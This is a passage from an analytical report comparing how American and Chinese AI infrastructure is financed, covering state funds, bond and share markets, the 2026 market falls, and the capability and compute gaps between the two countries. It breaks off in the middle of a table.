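### How it becomes a stake

The state also buys stakes in projects and companies. China's three policy banks are state banks that lend to carry out government aims. By late October they had provided 800 billion yuan under a special program for 2026, partly to support slowing infrastructure investment, according to Fan (2026), *China's Policy Banks Complete 800 Billion Yuan Financing Push*.

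The largest of them, China Development Bank, supplied 365 billion yuan of the total as project capital, the owners' money that a project needs before ordinary banks will lend to it. Those projects will cost 5.5 trillion yuan, so each yuan from the bank supports about 15 yuan of construction. The bank gave 179 billion yuan, or 49% of its capital for these projects, to a group of fields that includes AI, the digital economy, green energy, biopharmaceuticals and consumption, according to Xinhua's *중국가개발은행, AI·디지털 경제 등에 정책금융 자금 집행...72조원 훌쩍* (2026). There is no separate figure for AI, and the 49% could include wind farms as well as AI data centers.

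The Chinese government supports companies mainly through guidance funds, state investment funds that put public money into favored industries and attract other investors. In *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Leia Wang describes a 100 billion yuan venture fund that the central government launched in 2025. It invests in three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds, usually run by private managers who choose the companies. Other investors add money at each stage, which the government hopes will bring the total to a trillion yuan.

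Another national fund, with 60 billion yuan, invests in young companies throughout the AI supply chain. The "Big Fund," formally the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, invests in chipmaking. It received 139 billion yuan when it started in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Its money helped build up SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and the memory maker YMTC.

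Investors eventually want to sell their stakes, often after the company lists on a stock exchange. Regulators have made listing harder for most companies but easier for those with technology that Beijing wants. Since June 2025, the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies, has again allowed some companies to list before they make a profit. The state therefore influences who invests early and who can sell later, often without owning the company.

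| State program | Headline sum | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Relending facility | 1.2 trillion yuan limit | Technology companies and new equipment, with AI and chips added in April 2026 |
| Policy-bank program for 2026 | 800 billion yuan | Project capital for infrastructure and new industries |
| Big Fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan | Chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Venture guidance fund | 100 billion yuan | Chips, quantum technology, biopharmaceuticals, AI and other fields |
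| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan | AI |

These sums total about 2.5 trillion yuan, of which only 60 billion is for AI alone. Some are limits or multi-year commitments, so the total is not a single year's spending. Neither is the often-quoted 7.7 trillion yuan in guidance funds, which Wang says counts promised capital, some of it for ordinary infrastructure.

### Does the state pay for frontier models?

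The known deals of 2026 give a rough idea of who pays. ByteDance's loan is worth about 199 billion yuan. The share sales by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu could reach 250 billion, including Zhipu's convertible bonds. Tencent's bonds are worth about 70 billion. Together, these deals could total about 520 billion yuan, or 56% of Rhodium's 932 billion. But companies will spend much of this money after 2026, and some of it will go to salaries or old debts. The total also omits bank loans that telecom operators and data-center companies must have but that never made the news.

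Direct state money is harder to estimate. If AI received a fifth of what China Development Bank gave to the broad category that includes it, that would be about 36 billion yuan. If the national AI fund spends its money evenly over five years, that adds 12 billion yuan a year. Money from the other policy banks and the venture funds might bring the total to between 50 and 90 billion yuan.

| Source of money | Known or estimated sums in 2026 | Rough share of AI spending |
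|---|---|---|
| Companies' profits and savings | The remainder | 45–65% |
| Bank loans | 199 billion yuan to ByteDance, plus smaller loans | 15–25% |
| New shares | Up to 250 billion yuan | 10–20% |
| Policy-bank capital and state funds | 50–90 billion yuan | 5–10% |
| Bonds | 70 billion yuan | 3–7% |

These shares are guesses and could easily be wrong by half, but only a much bigger error would make the state the main payer. Even if every bank loan counted as state money, the state's share would be about a third. Counting the profits of the three big telecom operators as state money would raise it somewhat, because the government controls them but the table lists their profits as company money. The table excludes the Big Fund because it pays for chip factories, not data centers. Spread over five years, the fund's third phase would be about 69 billion yuan a year.

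The common picture is more accurate for startups. State-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money that went into Chinese venture funds in 2024, according to Wang, and they have led some of the largest investments in AI companies. Foreign investors have mostly left. They took part in 55% of venture deals by value in 2018 and about 20% in 2023. They would have little money left to pull out in a Western panic.

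But the leading models come from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, which get most of their money from sources other than the state. Rhodium expects the state to keep concentrating on chips instead of frontier laboratories. The main reason to doubt this is a reported $295 billion program of centrally run data centers, about twice what China will spend on AI infrastructure this year. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission mentions the program but gives no timetable. If Beijing builds it, the state's share of funding could rise a great deal.

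### Why state money is slow to stop

If Chinese AI shares lost 40% of their value, as the STAR50 index did in 2026, very little in the state's financing system would change. The bank in Jiangsu would still have its 30% target. The central bank would still offer cheap money, for up to three years with renewals. Regional funds would still have central government money to invest. Senior officials would have to rewrite the lists, limits and targets to stop this funding. Investors' nervousness would give them little reason to do so, because the leadership has put technological self-reliance at the center of its plan for 2026–2030.

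American bond buyers can stop lending in an afternoon without anyone's permission. The contrast with Chinese state funding is the best evidence for the premise that Chinese AI depends less on markets. But this contrast applies fully only to the state's own money, which supports chips and small companies more than the training of frontier models.

Beijing can also restrict tech companies quickly. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan, then investigated Tencent and other internet companies. They also forced the ride-hailing company DiDi to leave the New York stock exchange. Wang lists this crackdown among the reasons why venture fundraising had fallen by 2024 to its lowest level in almost a decade. Chinese AI companies are more exposed to regulators than American ones are, though less exposed to bond markets.

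### Where the patience ends

On paper, guidance funds can wait 15 to 20 years for a return. Wang interviewed investors, financial advisers and startup employees in China, and found that the real horizon is often three to five years. Local officials change posts about that often, and they want visible results before their next review. Many officials make companies promise local investment in return for funding, so a company may open an office it does not need instead of paying for more research.

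More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a buyback clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's stake with interest if it fails to list by an agreed date or misses some other target. For example, if an investor puts in 100 million yuan at 8% interest, compounded annually, and the company has not listed after the agreed four years, it owes about 136 million yuan. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is also personally liable. Investors have begun to pursue founders' own assets, and founders who cannot pay can end up on a national blacklist of debtors.

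Few companies can list when the market is falling, so many would miss their listing deadlines at about the same time. Investors would then have little reason to hold back, because guidance from China's Supreme People's Court gives them six months to use their redemption rights. Equity that had seemed long-term would become debt, due when money is hard to raise. The strongest laboratories may well avoid this. DeepSeek's investors offered up to twice what it asked for, so it could presumably have refused a redemption clause, but a weaker laboratory might have had to accept one.

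State money can also go to the wrong place. Between 2023 and 2024, developers and local governments proposed more than 500 data-center projects. A national plan was supposed to steer them to western provinces with cheap power, but many were proposed elsewhere. Many data centers have since stood idle or run at only 20–30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Some sites are too small or too scattered, and others contain old Nvidia chips or unreliable Chinese ones, so they are of little use to a laboratory that needs more compute for its next model.

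In 2026 regulators reportedly barred local governments and state-owned companies from building small data centers, and confined large ones to national hubs. They were trying to correct a construction rush that their own 2022 plan had set off. Wang thinks the system works because, although it loses investors' money, it cuts prices, spreads the technology and leaves a few strong companies, as happened with electric cars. This argument is more convincing for China's market share than for its progress at the frontier.

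### Weak banks and poorer local governments

Chinese banks are not in good health. Their net interest margin, the gap between what they earn on loans and what they pay for funds, fell from about 2.7% in 2014 to 1.42% at the end of 2025, according to Rhodium Group's *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026). Their total profits have not grown since 2023. About 86% of listed banks have margins below the level the industry considers sustainable.

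Officially, 1.5% of Chinese banks' loans are bad, but independent estimates are closer to 10%. If the higher figure is right, banks are using much of their new lending to keep existing borrowers from defaulting. New lending in the first half of 2026 was 17% lower than a year earlier, even though interest rates were at record lows.

Local governments are in worse trouble. They raise money by selling land to developers, and their land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.15 trillion in 2025. Rhodium finds that land sales and China's other two main sources of government revenue together fell by almost 1.1 trillion yuan in 2025. That was more than its estimate of China's total hardware investment in AI and robotics that year.

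China's AI spending is small compared with its banking system. Chinese banks were making about 15.6 trillion yuan of new loans a year in early 2026, and this year's entire AI buildout, at 932 billion yuan, would take up 6% of that. Beijing could order the banks to fund all of it, and they could do so for years without becoming any weaker than they already are. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which is usually critical of Beijing, thinks heavy state control makes a sudden banking crisis unlikely.

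The weakness would show up in local government funding. A city that has lost half its land income has less money for its AI fund and for keeping a half-empty data center open. The central government would probably protect chipmakers first, because they matter most to its plan.

### Pan's "healthier" financing

On December 3, 2026, China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, said that AI investment in "some countries," which he did not name, relies heavily on risky borrowing and on shadow banking, which is lending by firms that are not banks. He added that some large AI companies there have lent so much to smaller ones that they act almost like financial institutions. He said China's main model developers have "healthier financing structures," with more share capital and little complicated debt (Xinhua, *China's central bank to strengthen financing support for AI companies*, 2026).

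Pan is largely right about the laboratories. DeepSeek can keep the 51 billion yuan it raised in June whatever happens to its value, unless it agreed to a buyback clause. His description is less accurate for the companies that own most of the data centers. ByteDance's loan was the second-largest dollar loan in Asia this year, and Tencent is borrowing more than it has in years.

Like their American rivals, Chinese labs that lose money will have to keep selling shares, so Rhodium thinks further expansion in China probably depends on the stock market. But Chinese finance as a whole doesn't rely much on shares, which make up only about 3% of what officials call "direct financing." Most of that financing is government bonds.

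If Pan is right that Chinese AI is funded mainly by shareholders, it depends less on the state than many Western writers suppose and is less protected when share prices fall. He promised more support for AI companies and a monetary policy that stays "appropriately accommodative," according to Yicai Global's *PBOC to Improve Financing Support System for AI Firms, Governor Says*. He also warned that one country's AI troubles could spread to others through financial markets, which suggests he thinks Chinese AI is exposed to them.

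## What did the market falls of 2026 show in each country?

AI shares fell sharply in both countries in the second half of 2026, and American lenders became much warier of risky data centers. This was a partial test of the first two premises, that American AI depends on market finance and that Chinese AI depends on it less. If both are right, lenders' caution should have delayed construction in the United States, while the share crash in Shanghai should have had little effect on construction in China.

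### Discounts from July

The trouble in the US began with the riskiest borrowers. Developers sold four high-yield data-center bonds between July and the end of September, all for less than face value. Only three of the previous ten had sold at a discount, according to Morgan Stanley figures in 华尔街见闻. The discounts were small; Zenith Arc, for example, got 99.5 cents on the dollar in August for bonds to build a data center that the trading firm Jane Street will rent. But the bonds lost value once trading began, until they yielded more than older bonds with the same rating.

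A loss like that makes the next sale harder. In 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management explains that nobody wants to be the first to buy a loan that is likely to fall below its issue price soon after the sale, even if it may pay well over its whole life.

Government interest rates were rising too. The Federal Reserve raised its benchmark rate in September for the first time since 2023, and the ten-year Treasury yield reached about 5.19% on October 14, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, attributed part of the rise in Treasury yields to the technology companies' bond sales, which compete for the same investors. One banker told The Information that investors who used to accept slow construction and inexperienced developers could now earn about as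 much from safer bonds.

Good projects also had to pay more to borrow. The highest-rated bonds backed by data-center rents yielded less than 5% at the start of 2026 and almost 7% by October. Long leases usually fix the rent, so the building's owner can't pass the increase on to tenants. Carolyn Campbell, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, thought these bonds would become much harder to sell if borrowing costs approached 8%.

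In September no AI company sold investment-grade bonds (those with a low risk of default) in the United States. Morgan Stanley called this a pause, as 高 reports in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断*. The large companies had borrowed early, and AI bond sales worldwide reached $113 billion in June. Permits and power connections were slowing new sites, and higher interest rates had forced some projects to renegotiate their terms. The bank expected the hyperscalers to sell bonds again before the end of the year, and they did.

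### CoreWeave in October

CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of bonds in April at an interest rate of 9.75%. On October 14 they were trading at 81 cents on the dollar, a price at which a buyer would earn more than 15% a year if CoreWeave paid the interest and repaid the bonds in full. Traders usually call a bond distressed when it yields at least ten percentage points more than a government bond, and CoreWeave's had roughly reached that level. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% the same day. The company said its signed orders more than covered its debts.

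The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose throughout the autumn. The last column below gives the chance of default within five years that each price implies, assuming lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

| Date in 2026 | Yearly cost of five-year insurance, in basis points | Implied chance of default |
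|---|---|---|
| End of June | 547 | 37% |
| October 12 | 881 | 52% |
| November 5 | 1,268 | 65% |
| November 30 | About 1,300 | 66% |

The last price is a conversion of the quote from November 30, which combined an up-front payment with a yearly one.

CoreWeave still pays about $268 million a year in interest on the April bonds, but borrowing the same sum again at 15% would cost about $413 million a year. David Royal, Thrivent's chief investment officer, said that many of these companies borrow for short periods and could not refinance at 15%.

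Most other risky companies were still borrowing on fairly ordinary terms. The average high-yield bond yielded 3.16 percentage points more than Treasuries in mid-October. For bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, the gap was 12.67 points, up from 9.04 in early May. CoreWeave is rated above CCC, but its bonds traded like CCC bonds. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that called the fall one of the clearest market tests yet of private credit's growing role in AI.

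### Why lenders held back

More than 30 bankers, fund managers and other financiers involved in data-center deals said in October that raising money had become clearly harder over a few months. At least 18 data-center loans and bonds had double-digit yields. The private-equity firm KKR was avoiding remote sites because it doubted that anyone else would want the buildings after the first lease ended. Its rival Carlyle had turned down several deals.

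One common worry was contracts that let the customer leave. A hedge fund rejected a deal because the other side could withdraw if the project ran more than three months late. Under such a contract, if the local utility connects a site four months late, the customer may leave, and the rent that was going to repay the loan is lost. Oracle's dispute over its New Mexico site had made lenders think harder about this risk, and a lender who refuses a loan because of it may delay the next site too.

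Some banks already had too much data-center debt. The head of technology lending at a large European bank said the bank was near its limit, and that selling loans or passing on their risk could take five months. If a bank is willing to hold $10 billion of such loans and can sell each one after two months, it can lend $60 billion a year. If selling takes five months, it can lend only $24 billion, so it has to turn borrowers away even if its opinion of data centers hasn't changed. Some of the insurers that usually take on part of the risk had reached their limits months earlier.

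AI companies raised only $5 billion in October from high-yield bonds and the similar loans that banks sell to investors, down from about $14 billion in September. All of it went to one neocloud, Volta Infrastructure Holdings, which had to offer a return of more than 11%. Morgan Stanley expected little more of this borrowing before the end of the year, according to 金融界's *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷，大摩警告新交易门槛抬升，“新云”债券波动或加剧* (2026). The bank thought developers might have to pay lenders more for construction risk, repay more of the loan before refinancing, or find tenants with better credit.

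That was a serious squeeze on a small part of the buildout. Up to early autumn, companies had sold about $6 billion of AI junk bonds a month. If sales stopped for six months, companies would borrow about $37 billion less, equal to 5% of what the hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. The shortfall would be larger if private lenders and banks also stopped lending.

### The midterm elections

The worst day for American shares came after the November 3 election, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress and many governorships, and voters in many places backed limits on data centers. The Dow Jones index rose 3% the next day, its best performance after a midterm election in 44 years, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. Shares in some of the largest technology companies also rose, but shares in CoreWeave and other small AI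 cloud companies fell, along with those of companies that supply power and equipment to data centers.

On November 5 the selling spread to the large companies. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and ended the day almost 12% below its October 6 record. Nvidia lost 9% and its rival AMD 17% (The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*, 2026). Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2.2% each. Shares of the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius had fallen by at least half in a month. The Dow lost more than 1,800 points, which was more than it had gained the day before (Compton, *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, 2026).

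Investors were mainly worried about permits. UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-center capacity that companies expect to add in the United States in 2028. Such pauses would slow American AI even if borrowing cost nothing. They would also make lenders more nervous about unfinished sites, so if some of that capacity arrives late, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay financing caused.

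The fall did not look like a general panic. Four of the eleven sectors in the S&P 500, including makers of food and household goods, were up that afternoon. Share prices recovered part of their losses the next day.

On November 5, highly rated AI bonds paid about 148 basis points more than Treasuries, compared with 77 for bonds from other highly rated companies, MarketWatch reports. On a $10 billion bond, the extra 71 basis points come to $71 million a year, which is little for a hyperscaler. By late October, technology companies with high credit ratings were paying about 6% to borrow, 1.4 percentage points more than a year earlier. Hyperscalers' spreads had widened by only about a quarter of a point in the first nine months of 2026, so most of the increase probably came from government rates.

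### The money that kept coming

The largest companies borrowed throughout, selling $67 billion of bonds between late October and November 5. The worst share falls came at the end of that period. A month earlier, some investors had wondered whether the bond market could absorb much more AI debt. Goldman Sachs still expected access to be "somewhat uneven" in 2027, depending on the borrower and market sentiment.

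Anthropic's share sale was a harder test, because the company had large losses and its shareholders had no promise of repayment. After November 5, analysts wondered whether the sale would have to be delayed. On November 19, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares rose 17% on their first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion.

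That one sale raised more than all the AI junk bonds sold between January and early autumn. The money would cover nearly two years of losses at Anthropic's 2025 rate, but less than a sixth of its commitments for computing and infrastructure. If a credit shock came in early 2027, Anthropic would be much safer than it was in October. A smaller company might not have managed such a sale. Shortly before, the AI infrastructure companies Elice, Firmus Grid and Nscale had all run into trouble with share sales.

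Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week, according to Terrats in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By December 4 they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

At the end of November the strongest borrowers could still raise money easily, but traders still thought CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, was likely to default. Brill reports that spreads on highly rated bonds as a whole were in the high 70s of basis points. Other companies were therefore paying almost nothing extra because of the hyperscalers' borrowing. Insuring CoreWeave's debt, however, cost about as much as it had on November 5.

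### The crash in Shanghai

Chinese AI shares fell earlier and much further than American ones. By October 27 the STAR50 index had lost about 40% in less than four months, or some $480 billion of market value, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). The Nasdaq was then only 6% below its record. The combined shares of the 300 largest mainland companies entered a bear market on October 22, meaning they had fallen at least 20% (ChinaTechNews.com, *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion*, 2026).

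The STAR50 crash had no obvious trigger. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the possibility that the United States and other countries would ban Chinese equipment from data centers. At the peak, STAR50 companies were worth almost 250 times their yearly profits, and even after the crash they were worth about 100 times, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq 100. If the price fell 40% while the ratio fell 60%, profits must have risen by around half. This arithmetic is rough, because the price and the ratio may not have peaked on the same day, but it suggests that shares fell because investors valued the profits less, not because the companies were failing.

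Some of the worst losses had little to do with Chinese AI. Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink make optical parts for data centers, and their shares fell about 60%, partly because Washington was moving to ban them from supplying American data centers. A ban would hurt their shareholders, but it might make their parts cheaper and easier to get for Chinese data centers.

Small investors lost heavily. They had ordered 8,000 times as many shares in the robot maker Unitree as it was offering them. Unitree began trading in August, and by late October its share price had halved. State-backed investors had been selling during the rally to keep prices down, but Chen Wensheng, a small-business owner in Hainan, said he had bought into it partly because state-backed funds had invested in companies like Unitree.

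Chang (2026), in *China AI stock bubble bursts as STAR 50 plunges 40%*, presents the crash as a setback for Beijing's technology ambitions. Beijing had wanted households to help fund AI by investing their savings in shares, but many now had reason to stay away. Hong Hao of Lotus Asset Management in Hong Kong expected many companies to abandon plans to list. A long slump would also trigger many of the buyback clauses in Chinese venture deals.

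### Did anyone stop building?

A fall in a company's share price leaves its cash unchanged, but the company must sell more shares to raise the same amount. If a company worth $20 billion needs $1 billion for chips, it can sell new shares equal to 5% of its existing ones. If its value falls by half, it has to sell 10%. The existing owners are left with a smaller share of the company, but it can still buy the chips. Investment falls if nobody will buy the shares, if the lower price makes lenders less willing to lend, or if managers decide the chips are no longer worth buying.

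In the United States, the financiers interviewed in October described higher costs, tougher terms and deals they had refused, but no large site where work had stopped for lack of a loan. Oracle's project in New Mexico was late because of its power supply. Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale, which may slow the projects but does not cancel them. After the elections, Morgan Stanley left its forecast of hyperscaler investment in 2027 unchanged. In September it had forecast about $1.4 trillion for six companies, well above what most analysts expected.

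Still, it is too early to conclude that the squeeze did no harm. People notice when a developer cancels a half-built site, but often not when one fails to get its first loan in October. The data center that loan would have funded would not have opened until 2027 or 2028 anyway. Oliver Chambers, who manages bond portfolios at Clark Capital, expected companies to build as many data centers as before, but more slowly.

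China's biggest technology companies also kept spending while the STAR50 fell. Tencent spent far more than a year earlier and ByteDance borrowed heavily, though Alibaba spent about 25% less than in the previous quarter.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance pay for most of China's data centers, but the crash barely tested them because none of them is in the STAR50. Alibaba and Tencent are listed in Hong Kong, and ByteDance is private. The index mainly covers chipmakers and other hardware companies, which also get the most help from the state. MetaX and Moore Threads, two designers of AI chips, lost half their value after July. Share prices have been low for only a few months, so it is too early to tell whether state money can replace money from nervous shareholders. If the two companies' spending holds up through 2027, that would be good evidence that it can.

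Laboratories in both countries also kept releasing new models through the autumn. Like Baker's evidence, this is weak because the chips were paid for before the falls.

### Comparing the two

In the market falls of 2026, American companies faced a mild rise in interest rates for everyone, a much larger rise in spreads for risky AI borrowers, and a fall in share prices. Chinese companies faced mainly a fall in share prices.

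| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Nasdaq down almost 12% in a month | STAR50 down about 40% in under four months |
| Risky borrowers | Double-digit interest rates, and one new deal in October | No comparable squeeze on credit |
| Largest companies | $67 billion of bonds from late October to November 5 | $29.6 billion loan to ByteDance and $5.7 billion of Tencent bonds |
| New listings | Three setbacks, then Anthropic's record sale | One fund manager expected many to stall |
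| Central bank | Raised interest rates in September | Kept money cheap |
| Investment | Morgan Stanley's 2027 forecast unchanged | Tencent's up sharply on the year, Alibaba's down on the quarter |

The first premise fits neoclouds and small developers well but hyperscalers poorly. Neoclouds and small developers lost nearly all access to market funding within about three months, although most had customers waiting for the chips. The hyperscalers borrowed more than they needed to survive and paid slightly more to do so.

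The second premise held, but credit was easy to get at the time. The big Chinese companies got through a share crash much worse than the American one while banks were competing to lend to them, so the crash did not show what they would do if banks stopped offering loans. The crash also came partly from outside China. Oil above $111 a barrel and Treasury yields near 5% were hurting risky investments around the world, so Chinese and American shares were under some of the same pressures.

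A deeper shock could look very different from the market falls of 2026. High-yield spreads averaged a little over three percentage points in October 2026, but they passed twenty in late 2008. The American economy was also still growing in the autumn of 2026, whereas in a recession customers would have less money to spend on AI.

The greatest difference would be in the guarantees. When lenders stopped trusting neoclouds, they asked for stronger companies to guarantee the loans, and such companies were available. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, warned that lenders may eventually become less willing to lend on this basis too, because so many projects depend on the same few guarantors, though he was not predicting a credit crunch. In late October, the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Meta and Nvidia reached record highs, which suggests that some traders had begun to worry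 about the guarantors as well. The guarantors kept borrowing, and as long as they can, a squeeze on neoclouds removes only the weakest part of the American buildout.

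## How large is the American lead, and is money what limits China?

Losing some neoclouds would help China only if the chips they had planned to buy would have kept American models ahead. In 2026 the best American models were roughly six months ahead of China's, and the United States had about seven times as much AI compute and spent five to seven times as much on AI infrastructure. It seems odd that China is only six months behind with a seventh of the compute, and the explanation affects how much damage a credit shock could do.

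### The lag in months

To measure capability lag, researchers give many models the same tests, put the results on one scale, and see how long ago an American model first matched the latest Chinese one. The research group Epoch AI compared models released since 2023 and found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and gives harder tasks more weight. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models in April. Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 on June 16. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

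Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open models have been four months behind on average. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, though this is not quite a comparison of countries. A Mozilla report also found a four-month gap, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

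### Are Chinese models already level?

Some people think the lead has gone. On July 16 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which "all but erased" it, in the words of Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). One ranking placed K3 third in the world, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

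Bloomberg Intelligence put the US–China AI gap at about 3% in the autumn, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that China is two to three months behind. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7% in March.

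A gap of a few percent can take months to close. Open models' four-month lag was about 8 points on Epoch's scale, or about 5% of the roughly 150 points that leading models scored at the end of 2025. Percentage gaps also shrink when a test is too easy to separate the best models, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show. The last column gives the best score among three American models: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

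| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American score |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing known software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on a web browser's code engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

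An index would show near-parity if it were made mostly of tests like the top two, and a large American lead if it were made of tests like the bottom two. PortBench is especially informative because CAISI has never published it, so no laboratory could have trained on its questions. Zhipu had rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

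K3 also looked weaker in outside tests by British and American institutes. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 known browser flaws, the best American models took full control of the target about 20 times, while K3 never did.

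Those tests cover only hacking, and Moonshot may have trained K3 for other things. CAISI is also part of the US government, which would like the US to be ahead. But a non-public test is better evidence than a developer's own list of benchmarks, so a lag of four to eight months seems more likely than parity.

### Models the public cannot use

Nearly all these comparisons use models that companies have released. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese laboratory finishes an equal one in October and releases it in November. The release dates would suggest a six-month lead, although the American laboratory finished its model nine months earlier.

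Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so the model gives some idea of what a company may hold back. It scored 57% on ExploitBench, against 38% for Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was also on general sale, nearly matched Mythos Preview on PortBench. A company's unreleased model may therefore be far ahead of its own products but not of its American rivals' models.

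A credit shock could distort the public comparison too. If a laboratory short of cash released its model in February instead of May, the visible lag would grow to nine months, even though neither country's AI development had sped up or slowed down.

### Counting the chips

Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022. Estimates of each country's share depend on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user.

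Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one.

The ratio is higher when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025 and that of the five big American hyperscalers at over 70%, or about 13 to one. These figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. American companies had sold about 20 million worldwide, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Adding the median would raise China's share to 8 or 9%, close to its share by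 location.

An older count shows a smaller American lead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 known systems and gives the United States about 75% of their total performance and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. China's share may still be understated because Chinese companies disclose so little. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds.

None of these counts shows who is using the chips. Compute that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is not included in China's total, so Chinese laboratories have somewhat more compute available than a seventh of the American amount.

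### Why is the lag so short?

The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, sevenfold growth takes a little over two years. If models depended only on a country's total compute, China would be about two years behind.

The American lead in models is smaller than the lead in compute, partly because many American chips serve customers rather than train new models. Chinese laboratories also use their chips efficiently and can learn from American models. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), yet in June 2026 Zhipu's model was only about six months behind. By Epoch's rough estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a sixteenth of the compute that OpenAI used for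 GPT-5, and the model scored 145 against GPT-5's 150.

So a credit shock that removed a third of new American compute would probably shrink the lead by less than a third, and possibly by much less, particularly if the laboratories maintained training and cut back on serving customers.

### Counting the money

By Rhodium's estimate, Chinese companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 is 15–20% of the American level. The spending gap is slightly smaller than the gap in compute, partly because a Chinese company gets less for its money. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs about $20,000 and that Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000. The B300 does nearly seven times as many calculations, so it does about 3.4 times as many per dollar. (The two are about equal in how much data they can move to and from memory per dollar, which matters more for some work.)

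The size of the gap depends on which measure of money is used. Stanford's figure of $285.9 billion for American private AI investment counts money that investors put into companies, so it excludes data centers that Amazon pays for out of its profits. The gap in revenue is wider than the gap in spending. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

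### The smallest of three amounts

A data center needs money, chips and electricity together. As a simple rule, the compute a country adds in a year is the smallest of three amounts:

- what its money could buy;
- what the available chips could provide;
- what the available power could run.

The smallest amount is the binding constraint, and increasing either of the others changes nothing that year.

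Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, cost $6.4 billion and uses 170 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That comes to about $80,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

Suppose a Chinese company has $8 billion and 190 megawatts of power, but its suppliers can deliver only 60,000 H100-equivalents this year.

| Budget | Money could buy | Chips available | Power could run | Compute added |
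|---|---|---|---|---|
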